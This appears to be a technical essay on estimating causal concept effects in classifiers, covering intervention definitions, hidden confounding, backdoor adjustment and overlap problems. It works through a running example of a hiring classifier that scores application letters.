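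A rule that admits only the simplest edit, which resembles Pearl's minimal change, has to specify how simplicity is measured. Jørgensen and colleagues examine this idea with a figure who can walk to any of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the three left positions give a reward, so a model based on sides predicts a reward with probability 2/3 for going left. This prediction is right if the simplest way of going left is to spread visits evenly over the three positions, but wrong if it is to take the shortest walk, because the nearest left position gives no reward. In the letters, a rule that admits only the shortest edit would probably select the stock phrase and give an effect of 0.02.

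Jørgensen and colleagues see the same gap in research on language models. A developer might try to make a model more honest by training it on human ratings or on a written set of principles, and researchers have no shared convention for deciding whether these are the same intervention.

### Labels, intentions and perceptions

In observational data, the labelling rule determines which inputs have the concept and therefore the weight each wording receives. Suppose wording is unrelated to style in a set of 1,000 letters, of which 300 contain the stock phrase, 150 a management title, 50 a club office, and 500 none of these. A careful reader labels the 500 letters with any of these wordings as mentioning leadership. Comparing them with the other 500 gives 0.100 again.

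A keyword search for "leadership" finds only the 300 letters with stock phrases, whose average gain is 0.02. The other 700 letters now include those with management titles, so their average gain is 0.063 and the estimated effect is −0.043. The keyword label defines a different contrast, in which many letters about leadership count as letters without it. The scores are still measured correctly, and the comparison is unconfounded.

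Cut-offs on a scale work in the same way. VanderWeele and Hernán analyse data on 229 older adults whose loneliness was scored from 20 to 80 by questionnaire, and split them into two groups at 35. The lonelier group later scored 2.44 points higher on a 60-point depression scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85), after adjustment for earlier depression, earlier loneliness and other characteristics. If those adjustments suffice, the difference estimates the result of a trial that assigns each person a random level of loneliness from either above or below 35. VanderWeele and Hernán say that no one could realistically run this trial, but an analyst can often run the equivalent for a text classifier. If "formal" means a formality score above the median, the analyst can draw a random score from above the median and rewrite a letter to match it.

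For images, an intervention must also specify what stays the same. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) defines an intervention on an image-level property C as a switch to another image that has the new value of C and the old value of a second property S, which is correlated with the outcome but does not cause it. For "wears glasses", many images meet that description, some with sunglasses and some with reading glasses. The definition does not specify which of them to use, so it yields a single effect only if they all have the same effect on the classifier.

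A label also records what a reader noticed, which may differ from what the writer meant. In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) distinguish the property a writer intends from the property a reader infers, and assume in their analysis that the two always agree. This assumption is plausible when a reviewer sets out to write a negative review, but less plausible when the writer is being ironic, or when the writer and reader have different ideas of what is polite.

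When what a writer intends to convey differs from what readers recognise, the two define different interventions. Suppose readers miss one in five attempts to convey leadership because the wording is too oblique, and these missed attempts leave the score unchanged. If recognisable mentions add 0.10 to the score on average, deciding to write about leadership adds only 0.08. The applicant should care about the 0.08, while the 0.10 is relevant to an auditor who inserts visible passages. The classifier may also respond to phrases that human readers overlook, in which case some letters labelled C = 0 already carry part of the effect.

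### Names as bundled treatments

Unlike the realizations discussed so far, a name on an application letter can express several concepts at once. Auditors testing whether a classifier treats applicants differently by race or gender often change only the name, because nothing else in the letter indicates either one. But a name may also suggest age, religion, region or social class.

Survey researchers face the same difficulty with people. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, study experiments that describe an imaginary situation and vary one attribute of it. If the description calls a country a democracy, respondents also change their beliefs about where the country is, so the experiment measures the effect of democracy together with the effect of location. To isolate the effect of the attribute, the versions of the scenario must be information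 equivalent, meaning that respondents form the same beliefs about all the background features whichever version they read. The idea applies to a classifier, whether or not it has beliefs, if its training has tied a name to several properties that affect the score.

Suppose the job classifier subtracts 0.03 for names common in an ethnic minority and 0.05 for names common in poorer families. If an auditor replaces a majority name that suggests wealth with a minority name that suggests poverty, the score falls by 0.08. If the minority name also suggests wealth, the score falls by 0.03. Both figures are correct effects of changing the name. The 0.08 may be the figure that matters for a complaint about the treatment of an applicant with the first minority name, who loses that much whatever the reason. But it overstates the effect of ethnicity with class held fixed.

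Using a longer list of names averages out the quirks of individual names, but not an association that most of them share. If 80 per cent of the minority names suggest poverty and none of the majority names do, the average difference is 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.07, however many names the auditor uses. A better list includes, for both groups, some names that suggest poverty and some that don't, so that the auditor can compare minority and majority names with similar class associations. The auditor can also state the family background in every letter, although this works only if the classifier then relies on the statement instead of the name.

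Some people would object to holding class fixed, arguing that its association with ethnicity is part of how discrimination works. The auditor has to decide which concepts stay fixed before choosing the names.

### Writing the intervention down

The most direct remedy is to state the change as an instruction that another person could carry out. "Increase leadership" is too loose. "Add one sentence saying that the applicant managed staff in a paid job, give the job title, and change nothing else" leaves much less to the editor's judgment. It also narrows the concept, so the report should call it "mentions a management job" and not "mentions leadership". Wording also matters when a language model rewrites the text. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) notes that asking for a "more helpful" answer and asking for one with additional relevant information can change different attributes.

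If the question is about the broad concept, the analyst has to choose weights for its wordings and say where they come from. Corpus frequencies suit a question about letters as people now write them, and a hand-labelled sample is enough to estimate them. A question about a policy may need different weights. VanderWeele and Hernán discuss a heart disease study that examined two ways of getting everyone to exercise for at least half an hour a day. One had inactive people exercise for exactly 30 minutes, and the other gave them durations drawn from active people with similar characteristics. Similarly, an analyst could add the stock phrase to every letter that doesn't mention leadership, for a gain of 0.02, or add wordings in their usual proportions, for a gain of 0.10.

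An analyst should report the range across realizations along with the average. Spirtes and Scheines regard the full set of possible effects as the most informative answer when nothing more is known about how the manipulation will be carried out. They call it misleading to report one value without saying that others are possible. For the job classifier, a complete statement would give the corpus-weighted average of 0.100 and the range from −0.02 to 0.30. That range covers only the three wordings the analyst tried, and the effect of a fourth could fall outside it.

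If the report also lists the effect of each realization, readers can apply their own weights. An employer who hires school leavers might find that, of applicants who mention leadership, 20 per cent use the stock phrase, 20 per cent a job title and 60 per cent a club office. With those weights, the three effects average 0.052, about half the published figure.

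## Checking whether unlabelled properties travel with the concept

An analyst who has settled on an exact wording can still go wrong by comparing existing letters that contain it with existing letters that don't, because the two groups usually differ in other ways. For example, Bjøru and colleagues point out that age and gender are correlated in CelebA, so comparing the scores of old and young faces also compares men with women. A property confounds the comparison if it is more common alongside the concept and changes the classifier's output, but does not result from the concept.

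Take the job classifier again, score = 0.2 + 0.1C + 0.6Z, and a set of letters of which half are formal. Leadership appears in 90 per cent of the formal letters and 10 per cent of the informal ones. Suppose that the applicant's profession explains this pattern, and that writing about leadership does not itself make anyone more formal. The average scores are

with leadership: 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.84

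without leadership: 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

The difference is 0.58, nearly six times the true effect of 0.1. The other 0.48 comes from style, which adds 0.6 to the score and is 80 percentage points more common in the first group.

### The backdoor formula over labelled concepts

Correcting the comparison requires labels for style, which serve as the adjustment variable in the backdoor formula. Writing the formula in terms of the generative process shows where it can fail. Let Z stand for all the labelled concepts other than C, and N for everything else that shapes the letter, so that X = g(C, Z, N). Setting C by intervention leaves Z and N as they were. The average output is therefore

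E[f(X) | do(C=c)] = Σₐ P(Z=a) · E[f(g(c, a, N))]

The last factor is an average over imagined letters. If N is unrelated to C and Z, however, the real letters with C=c and Z=a contain the same mixture of N as letters in general, and their average score can take its place:

E[f(g(c, a, N))] = E[f(X) | C=c, Z=a]

Substituting this into the first line gives the backdoor formula. Each style now has a weight of 0.5, so the average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60 with leadership and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 without it. The difference is 0.1.

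The backdoor adjustment formula gets its name from causal diagrams, in which the misleading association runs backwards along an arrow into the concept and then forwards through style to the score. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that the formula has become popular in machine learning. It also warns that many recent methods use "causal feature" to mean information decoded from an image rather than a factor that generated it. Which variables to adjust for depends on the causal diagram, so a set that is right for one meaning may be wrong for the other.

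### A property that nobody labelled

Now replace the classifier with one that ignores leadership and rewards famous employers:

score = 0.15 + 0.6Z + 0.2U

U is 1 if the letter names a famous employer, and the analyst has no label for it. In both styles, 75 per cent of the letters that mention leadership name such an employer, against 25 per cent of the others. The four group averages are still 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, so the backdoor formula again returns 0.1. But adding a sentence about leadership to a letter would not change its score. The whole estimate is the 0.2 that a famous employer adds to the score, multiplied by the 50-percentage-point gap in how often the two groups of letters name one.

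The derivation fails at its second step because N includes U and is no longer unrelated to C. Gao and Chen (2024) show in general that unobserved concepts can bias the estimated effects of observed ones. They propose adding pseudo-concepts, which are uncorrelated with the labelled concepts, to a linear model of the classifier's output. In an ordinary least-squares fit, though, adding variables that are uncorrelated with the existing ones leaves the existing coefficients unchanged. The pseudo-concepts can improve the prediction, but they cannot remove the bias, which comes from the part of U that is correlated with leadership.

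Formal letters that mention leadership score 0.95 with a famous employer and 0.75 without one, so an analyst who looks at individual scores could infer that some unlabelled property matters. Reading the letters might show which one. Even then, the data do not determine the effect, because two different histories could have produced them.

In the first history, an applicant's career determines both which employers the letter names and whether it mentions leadership. Setting C to 1 does not change which employers are named, and the effect is 0. In the second, applicants first decide whether to write about leadership, and some of those who do then name a famous employer they would otherwise have left out. Setting C to 1 raises the share of letters that name a famous employer from 25 to 75 per cent, and the effect is 0.1. Both histories produce the same letters, labels and scores in the same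 proportions, so neither a larger sample nor a better statistical model of the letters can distinguish them.

Only knowledge of how people write applications can show whether unlabelled properties vary with the concept. Bjøru and colleagues similarly note that learning a causal model of the concepts in photographs usually requires expert knowledge to supplement the data. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) gives an example from social media. The posts most likely to receive a note may be those that would have spread differently anyway, so comparing posts with and without notes mixes the note's effect with other differences between the posts.

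### What an analyst can test

Once someone has thought of a property, the analyst can check both conditions for confounding. Labelling a few hundred letters by hand shows whether, among equally formal letters, those that mention leadership are more likely to name famous employers. The analyst can also swap the employers' names and rescore the letters to see whether the names affect the classifier's scores.

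When effects are additive, the bias is the product of the two results. The same calculation shows how strong an unknown property would have to be to account for the whole of an estimated effect of 0.1. A property with an effect of 0.2 would have to differ in frequency between the groups by 50 percentage points, and one with an effect of 0.5 by 20 points.

Software can suggest properties to check. *Bias Identification via Gradient Probes on Concept Decompositions* looks for properties that mislead a trained image classifier, without needing labels for them. It starts from the classifier's mistakes on a held-out set, such as a waterbird classified as a landbird. This is sensible, but it could miss the famous employers. If past hiring decisions also favoured them, a classifier trained on those decisions could favour them too without this being counted as a mistake.

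A label is not enough if it is often wrong. Suppose a program labels style and gets one letter in ten wrong, whether or not the letter mentions leadership. For the first classifier, the true effect is 0.1. Among letters labelled "formal", 98.8 per cent of those that mention leadership really are formal, but only 50 per cent of those that don't. The average score is 0.893 for letters that mention leadership and 0.5 for the rest. The gap is the same among letters labelled "informal", so the adjusted estimate is 0.39, which still contains most of the bias that the adjustment was meant to remove.

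Errors do this much damage here because leadership and style are so strongly correlated that most letters in the rare combinations are mislabelled. Predicted labels are common. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) applies the backdoor formula to text classification when a separate classifier has to predict the confounder, such as the writer's gender. An analyst who uses predicted labels to measure a concept effect should check a sample by hand, estimate the error rates and correct for them.

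### Recovering the hidden property from images

An unlabelled property is often visible in a photograph. Lighting, for example, affects the pixels even if nobody recorded it. *Identifiable Estimation of Causal Concept Effects under Visual Latent Confounding*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR lists for 2026, tries to use this. Its method, UnCoVAEr, learns a numerical summary of the unlabelled factors from the images and adjusts for that summary as if it were a label.

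UnCoVAEr is a variational autoencoder, in which one neural network compresses an image into a few numbers, the latent variables, and a second network rebuilds the image from them. Such models are generally not identifiable, as *Show Me Examples* (2026) notes in its review of the field. Suppose two latent variables represent lighting and hair colour, and they are independent and follow the same bell curve. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables, each a mixture of lighting and hair colour, with exactly the same distribution. A suitably altered second network would rebuild the same images from them. It is therefore impossible to tell from any number of images which pair is correct, and adjusting for one of the mixtures would not remove the effect of lighting.

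An auxiliary variable can break the tie. If lighting varies more in one group of images than in another while hair colour varies equally in both, the rotated variables are correlated in at least one group and the original ones are not. A model that requires independent latent variables within every group can then reject the rotation. This is the idea behind the identifiable variational autoencoder, or iVAE. Lecture slides by Bacciu list the conditions of the earlier result that iVAE adapts:

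- the hidden variables follow distributions from the exponential family, which includes the bell curve;
- the model has as many latent variables as there are hidden variables;
- the distributions differ enough between groups.

The method then recovers each hidden variable, though the variables may be in a different order and their scales may be stretched. This is enough for adjustment, because grouping photographs by brightness gives the same groups as grouping them by the square root of brightness.

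UnCoVAEr uses the observed concepts and the outcomes as its auxiliary variables. The paper proves that, under what it calls standard assumptions, the summary the method learns is sufficient for backdoor adjustment. It also reports less bias for UnCoVAEr than for methods that adjust for image features, generate counterfactual images or use other latent variables. The comparisons used CelebA and MorphoMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with controlled variations in shape.

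The result is encouraging, but measuring bias requires knowing the true effect, so the tests cannot confirm that the assumptions hold in an ordinary collection of photographs. The method also assumes that the unlabelled factors influence the concepts. In the famous-employers example, a perfect summary of U would be the same in both histories. To estimate the total effect, an analyst should adjust for that summary in the first history but not in the second.

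*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) describes a related method that recovers hidden concepts from simulated data when its conditions hold, whereas a baseline model fails to separate most of them. On pictures of clothes, the method finds recognisable properties, such as a pullover's sleeve length and a boot's heel height, but some concepts remain entangled across classes.

### Why some papers call the hidden confounder unidentifiable

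Attempts to learn a confounder with a neural network go back to *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (2017), which introduced the causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE). CEVAE assumes that the confounder is unobserved but that the data contain noisy proxies for it. The network learns a latent variable from the proxies, the treatment and the outcome, and the analyst then adjusts for this variable. In the original experiments, CEVAE was more robust to hidden confounding than the methods it was compared with.

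Its main theorem states that the estimate is correct if the model recovers the joint distribution of the confounder and everything observed. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) objects that the theorem assumes the difficult part. Earlier results on proxies needed much more, including two proxies with a specific structure. In the case of the style labels, an analyst cannot tell how often a program is wrong from its labels alone. If a second program made its mistakes independently, the rate at which the two disagreed would give information about the errors of both.

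Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, tested CEVAE on simulated data for which correct methods exist. When all the variables were normally distributed, a linear version with one latent variable provably gave the correct effect, given unlimited data and a perfect fit. With a second, unnecessary latent variable, the model converged to a wrong effect from some starting values, while fitting the data as well as a model with the right effect. This was rare in practice because training usually switched off the extra variable.

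When the true confounder was binary, the older analytical method converged to the correct effect as the sample grew, but the standard CEVAE, which assumes a normally distributed latent variable, did not. A version of CEVAE with a binary latent variable could also converge to the correct effect, though its training sometimes got stuck. An analyst therefore needs to know roughly what kind of variable the hidden confounder is before modelling it.

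Concept effects pose a further difficulty for CEVAE, which assumes that the proxies are independent of the outcome given the latent variable and the treatment. If the proxy is the whole photograph and the outcome is a classifier's score, the score is a function of the proxy, so the assumption holds only if the latent variable and the concept together determine the score.

Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding*, take the position that the data generally cannot settle the matter. Their example uses images of coloured digits, in which an unobserved variable influences both which digit appears and whether the background is green or blue. Three ordinary image generators reproduced the misleading association between digit and colour. A causal model that allows for hidden confounding came closer to the truth, and it gave nearly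 the same answer each time it was retrained from a different random starting point. That agreement does not show that the answer is right, because many other answers fit the data equally well.

When nothing is known about confounding, the range of possible effects can be wide. The economist Charles Manski worked out how to calculate it. In the letters, the half that mention leadership average 0.84. The other half could have scored anything from 0 to 1 if they had mentioned it, so the average under do(C=1) lies between 0.42 and 0.92. Likewise, the average under do(C=0) lies between 0.13 and 0.63. The effect is therefore between −0.21 and 0.79. Calculating the range separately for formal and informal letters, then averaging, gives the same result. Labelling the letters' style narrows the answer to 0.1 only if the analyst also assumes that there are no other confounders.

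Chen and colleagues accept this uncertainty and try to show it. Their method trains a series of models that differ in how much uncertainty they leave about which hidden group an image belongs to. The models fit the data about equally well but predict different results for the same intervention. Running a classifier on the images from each model would give one concept effect per model. The spread of these effects could still be too narrow, because Chen and colleagues do not guarantee that their models cover every possibility.

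Chen and colleagues' result and UnCoVAEr's can both be right because they rest on different assumptions. Chen and colleagues require a label only for the concept the user wants to change, and they assume little else about the model beyond bounded values and smooth relationships. UnCoVAEr requires labels for outcomes as well as concepts. Any proof of the iVAE type also needs restrictions on how the hidden variables are distributed and how they differ between groups. Those restrictions rule out the alternative models that Chen and colleagues' assumptions allow.

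*Controlling for discrete unmeasured confounding in nonlinear causal models* (2024) and Chen and colleagues both represent the hidden confounder as a choice among finitely many groups. Chen and colleagues prove that models of this form can approximate every smooth model they consider, so assuming finitely many groups excludes almost nothing. The 2024 paper can detect and correct the confounding because it also assumes that each group follows a bell curve, that a function made of linear pieces turns the hidden variables into the observed ones, and that the causal order is known.

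Other papers obtain identification by assuming that each hidden confounder affects many of the observed variables, which Wang and Shah (2025), in *Latent confounding in high-dimensional nonlinear models*, call dense confounding. This assumption might hold for a career adviser who changes the layout, vocabulary and length of every letter, but it would not hold for one whose only habit is to recommend mentioning leadership and famous employers. Almodóvar, Javaloy and colleagues (2025), in *DeCaFlow*, require the analyst to supply the causal graph and use proxies where the graph alone does not identify the effect.

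Each of these assumptions might be reasonable for a particular dataset. The analyst has to defend it with knowledge of where the images or letters came from, because models that give the wrong effect can also fit the data well.

### Closing the path by design

Bahadori and Heckerman proposed an earlier remedy for confounding in concept-based explanations. Their causal graph includes an unobserved confounder that affects both the image and the recorded concepts. To filter it out, they predict each concept from the class label and keep only the predicted part. This works if the label is unrelated to the confounder. That would be doubtful in hiring data, since a career at famous employers may influence both the hiring decision and the letter.

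Amazon's *Improving explainable AI's explanations* reports that a model with such a regression step was 25 per cent more accurate than an otherwise identical model without it. Its accuracy also improved more than the other model's when the researchers repeatedly discarded the least relevant tenth of its 312 concepts and retrained it. Both results suggest the filtered concepts are more useful for prediction, but neither involves comparing an estimated concept effect with a known one.

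Rountree and colleagues avoid hidden confounding by building their network on a frozen, trained one and computing a new output from the concept vectors alone. The output is h(M, noise), where M is the concept vectors and h is the final part of the network. For any fixed value m, h(m, noise) depends only on the noise in that final part, which is independent of everything that determined M, so ignorability follows.

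The same argument would work for the pixels of any image classifier. Rountree and colleagues avoid the uncertain step from concept to pixels by placing the concept inside the network, but they must then ensure that the vector labelled "leadership" represents only leadership.

Training only partly ensures that a concept's vector excludes unlabelled properties. The vector's length indicates whether the concept is present, but its direction can represent how the concept appears in the particular input. A leadership vector could therefore also carry information about famous employers, in which case replacing the vector would change both. Rountree and colleagues assume that their list of concepts covers the main factors behind the output.

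One measure of success is the share of the effect that flows through concepts present in the input. In a task where one aircraft follows another, mislabelling 10 per cent of the training data cut this share from 97.3 to 71.6 per cent, although the network recognised the concepts almost as accurately as before. So accurate recognition is poor evidence that the vectors do what their names suggest.

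The effects also belong to the new network, not the original classifier. Rountree and colleagues train the new output to match expert actions or correct labels rather than the original network's outputs. Two networks can succeed at the same task for different reasons. On bird photographs, for example, concepts that were present accounted for 91.3 per cent of the effect in their network but 41.6 per cent in a standard concept-based model, although both recognised the concepts with at least 97 per cent accuracy.

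Training the new network to copy the original's scores would not be enough either. Take the classifier that rewards famous employers and ignores leadership, and fit a replacement that receives only the labels for leadership and style. The replacement that best predicts the original scores is

score = 0.2 + 0.1C + 0.6Z

The replacement's concept effect for leadership is exactly 0.1, with no confounding inside the replacement, while the effect in the original classifier is 0. The replacement has turned the hidden correlation into a real dependence on leadership.

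This objection no longer applies if the employer uses the replacement to score applicants, because the replacement's effects are then the ones that matter. *From Black-box to Causal-box* (2025) gives a reason to build classifiers that way from the start. It calls a class of models causally interpretable if all the models in it give consistent predictions under counterfactual changes, and proves that models mapping inputs directly to labels never meet this standard. But an auditor with an existing classifier still has to test it on changed inputs.

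### Hidden properties in randomised text experiments

Feldman and colleagues explain that randomising who reads which text does not remove this kind of confounding. Fong and Grimmer (2021) had already shown this in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* for texts such as political advertisements. If advertisements that attack an opponent also tend to be angrier, random assignment cannot separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the anger.

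Randomisation helps even less with a fixed classifier, because there are no differences between readers to balance out and all the confounding lies in the texts. For the letters, a sufficient condition is that the unlabelled properties that affect the score are, taken together, unrelated to leadership among equally formal letters, but the famous employers violate this condition.

Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reduce the problem by having a language model produce the texts. The researcher can then record the model's internal representation of each text rather than guess from the words what else might have varied. Imai and Nakamura use this representation to estimate a "deconfounder", which summarizes the other properties that influence the outcome, and adjust for it. They test the approach in simulations based on Fong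 and Grimmer's candidate biographies.

The internal representation also contains the concept under study. Adjusting for all of it would mean comparing texts that match in every respect, including whether they mention leadership, but estimating the effect of leadership requires texts that differ in whether they mention it. The summary therefore has to keep the information about famous employers and leave out the information about leadership.

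## Deciding how much of the input to adjust for

Any unlabelled property can bias an estimate, so an analyst could try to adjust for all of them at once by using the whole input X as the adjustment variable A in the adjustment formula. Everything that can affect the classifier's score is in the text of the letter, so an analyst who compares only letters with identical text cannot overlook a property.

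Ignorability then holds, but only because the comparison is empty. The text settles both the score and whether the letter mentions leadership, so C never varies among letters with the same text, and nothing can be related to a quantity that doesn't vary. Overlap fails for the same reason:

P(C=1 | X=x) is 0 or 1 for every text x

For a text that mentions leadership, the formula also requires the average score of letters that have exactly this text but do not mention leadership. No such letters can exist, so a larger sample would not help.

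X is also a consequence of the concept, so adjusting for it holds fixed every word that conveys leadership and, as before, leaves no effect to measure.

Regression does not avoid the problem. Suppose an analyst trains a model to predict the score from both the label C and the full text. Write c(X) for the leadership label and z(X) for the style, each worked out from the text. Every real letter has C = c(X), so the rule

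score = 0.2 + aC + (0.1 − a)c(X) + 0.6z(X)

fits the scores perfectly for any value of a. The coefficient on C could be 0.1, 0 or −5, and no letter would contradict it.

*Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders* (Puli, Perotte and Ranganath, 2021) studies the general case, in which the confounder is a function of the same variables as the treatment. Its main example is genetics, where researchers estimate how gene variants affect disease and adjust for ancestry, which they calculate from those variants. Ignorability holds, but no set of variants occurs with two different ancestries. Without further assumptions, the data cannot identify the effect of changing the variants.

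An analyst can avoid this problem by studying the effect of a function of the input instead of the whole input. Puli and colleagues show that this effect is identifiable if the function still varies when the confounder is fixed. "Mentions leadership" meets this condition when the confounder is style, since both formal and informal letters may or may not mention leadership. This again means adjusting for labelled concepts, and it works only if the analyst can name the confounder.

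Their alternative condition requires that the confounder reach the outcome from a separate source rather than being recomputed from the treatment variables. A classifier receives only the text, so it has no separate source for style. An analyst who cannot list the confounders therefore needs a summary of the text, like the deconfounder described earlier.

### How extra detail destroys overlap

Adding detail to the summary makes ignorability more plausible and overlap less so. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, examine this tension for strict overlap, which requires every propensity to lie between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above 0. Many modern estimators need strict overlap because their variance grows without limit as propensities approach 0 or 1.

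Under strict overlap, the best guess about the concept at any value of the adjustment variables is right with probability at most 1 − η, so no method can predict the concept from those variables more accurately than that. The analyst can therefore check overlap by trying to predict the concept. If a program that sees only the summary is right 98 per cent of the time about whether a new letter mentions leadership, some propensities must lie within 0.02 of 0 or 1.

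Adjusting for many features can leave poor overlap even when each feature differs only slightly between the groups. Suppose half the letters mention leadership, and the summary records 100 minor features of style. Each feature is present in 60 per cent of the letters that mention leadership and 40 per cent of the others, independently of the other features within each group. Adjusting for one feature gives propensities of 0.6 and 0.4. With all 100, counting the features present in a letter predicts whether it mentions leadership with about 98 per cent accuracy, and only about 6 per cent of letters have a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9.

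D'Amour and colleagues prove more generally that the share of units with propensities between α and 1 − α cannot exceed the best prediction's error rate divided by α. In the example the error rate is 2.2 per cent, so at most 22 per cent of the letters can have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

Analysts often respond by trimming, which means discarding units with extreme propensities. Here they would discard 94 per cent of the letters and estimate the effect only for those whose style barely predicts whether they mention leadership. That effect may differ from the average effect over all letters unless mentioning leadership adds the same amount to every score.

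Discarding features is often better than discarding letters. Dropping a feature that predicts leadership but doesn't influence the score improves overlap without introducing bias. D'Amour and colleagues describe the prognostic score, a summary that keeps only what matters for the outcome, and note that overlap in such a summary is often a weaker requirement than overlap in the full set of variables.

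### Adjusting for two predicted outcomes

Gui and Veitch apply a similar idea to text. They study how a property such as politeness affects what readers do, and they call the overlap violations "apparent" because the full text can violate overlap even when the confounding part of it does not. They divide the text into three parts, according to what determines the words:

- W depends only on the concept, like the sentence "I have strong leadership skills";
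- M depends on both the concept and other properties, like the choice between "I ran a team" and "I was responsible for the direction of a team";
- O depends only on other properties, like the salutation.

Write Y for the outcome. The quantity they estimate is

E{ E[Y | M, O, do(C=1)] − E[Y | M, O, do(C=0)] }, averaged over texts with C = 1

They call it a controlled direct effect because it changes W while keeping M and O as they are in texts that have the concept. It is close to the isolated effect among inputs that have the concept.

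Their theorem shows that data can identify this effect under three conditions. The causal diagram must be right, including its assumption that W influences the outcome only by conveying the concept. M and O together must leave the concept uncertain, so that 0 < P(C=1 | M, O) < 1. And readers must perceive the concept that the writer intended.

The proof starts from the expected outcome for a given concept value and text, Q(c, X) = E[Y | C=c, X]. If W matters only by conveying the concept, it adds nothing once c is known, so

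Q(c, X) = E[Y | C=c, M, O]

Q(0, X) and Q(1, X) are then functions of M and O alone. The propensity given these two numbers is an average of propensities given M and O, all of which lie strictly between 0 and 1, so overlap also holds for the two numbers. The two numbers also contain everything in the text that is relevant to the expected outcome at either concept value, so adjusting for them is enough.

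The job classifier's score is 0.2 + 0.1C + 0.6Z, so the pair of scores at C = 0 and C = 1 is (0.8, 0.9) for every formal letter and (0.2, 0.3) for every informal one. Adjusting for this pair gives the same result as adjusting for style, even though nobody has labelled the style.

In practice, the pair Q(0, X) and Q(1, X) has to come from a fitted model. Gui and Veitch train DistilBERT, a small language model, with a separate output for each, then estimate the propensity from the two predictions. For each text that has the concept, they subtract the predicted outcome without the concept from the actual outcome. They average these differences and correct the average using the model's errors on texts without the concept, giving more weight to texts with high propensities.

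This correction makes the estimate less sensitive to a poor fit, because its bias depends on the product of the errors in the predicted outcomes and the propensities. Each error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/4) with sample size n, whereas an estimate from the predicted outcomes alone needs errors that shrink faster than n^(−1/2) for valid confidence intervals.

Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products. The concept was whether a review gave five stars rather than one or two, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. They simulated the outcome from these two variables and random noise, so they knew the true effect. In the setting with high noise, strong confounding and a true effect of 1, the raw difference between the groups had a bias of 2.140. Using the predicted outcomes alone reduced the bias to 0.548, and the full method reduced it to 0.049.

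The full method did worse than the predicted outcomes alone when noise was low, confounding was weak and there was no true effect, with a bias of 0.114 against 0.076. Its results also depended on how Gui and Veitch estimated the propensities. In the setting where the bias was 0.049, logistic regression did equally well, but nearest neighbours gave a bias of 0.372 and AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, gave 0.497.

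The confidence intervals were too narrow. The 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect in only 57 to 87 per cent of repetitions, depending on the setting. Intervals from predicted outcomes alone did far worse, containing it at most 2 per cent of the time. Gui and Veitch attribute the low coverage to errors in the predicted outcomes, because coverage came close to 95 per cent in the half of the simulated datasets where those predictions were most accurate.

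They also analysed consumer complaints to a US financial regulator, to see whether polite ones were more likely to get a response within 15 days. Polite complaints had a response rate 0.038 lower than the others. After adjustment, politeness appeared to raise the rate by 0.200 (95 per cent interval 0.171 to 0.229). The positive estimate fits the common expectation that politeness helps, but nobody knows the true effect, and the simulations suggest that the interval is too narrow.

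### When the outcome is a classifier's score

Gui and Veitch's theorem is about readers, and there is a good argument that it does not carry over to classifiers in general. The proof assumes that W has no influence beyond conveying the concept, but a classifier's score can depend on the exact words, including those that serve only to express leadership. The Amazon test could not reveal this problem because the simulated outcome depended on the star rating and the product type, not on the wording.

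Take the classifier that adds 0.30 for a management job title, adds 0.02 for a stock phrase and subtracts 0.02 for an office in a club. An informal letter without leadership scores 0.20. A network trained on letters that mention leadership will learn these differences, since they help it predict the score. If its prediction without leadership is also correct, informal letters have the following pairs:

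| Letter | Q(0, X) | Q(1, X) |
|---|---|---|
| Job title | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Stock phrase | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Club office | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| No leadership | 0.20 | Unknown |

The last entry is unknown because the score of a letter "with leadership" depends on the wording, and this letter has no leadership wording. The network will still return a number, perhaps the average of 0.30. In that case, an informal letter has the pair (0.20, 0.30) exactly when it lacks leadership, so the pair determines the concept and overlap fails again.

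The estimate could still be right if leadership passages do not affect the network's prediction without leadership. But the network learns that prediction from letters without such passages, so the data cannot show whether the passages would affect it.

If all three wordings added 0.10, every informal letter would have the pair (0.20, 0.30) and the theorem would apply. So the condition on W is much like treatment variation irrelevance, the assumption that every realization of a concept has the same effect. It is doubtful for both human readers and classifiers, but easier to check for a classifier, because the analyst can replace a stock phrase with a job title, leave the rest of the letter unchanged and see whether the score changes.

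The difficulty is not specific to one method. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the paper that proposed their deconfounder, Imai and Nakamura (2024) assume that the outcome depends on a text only through the treatment and a separate set of confounding features, and that neither is a deterministic function of the other. If a job title affects the score other than by conveying leadership, it has to count as a confounding feature. But any letter with that title mentions leadership, so the confounding features then determine the treatment.

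A narrower concept removes the conflict. The analyst can compare letters that contain a management job title with letters that don't mention leadership, and leave out letters with other wordings. If all management job titles have the same effect on the score, the pair for informal letters is (0.20, 0.50) in both groups.

### Removing the concept's words before summarising the rest

Even when a valid summary exists, training may not find it. Gui and Veitch add a third output to their network, which predicts the concept, to keep training from discarding information about confounders. Imai and Nakamura object that this makes overlap fail again. If a summary predicts the concept as well as the full text does, its propensities are also 0 or 1. Imai and Nakamura therefore learn their summary from the outcome alone and estimate the propensities afterwards.

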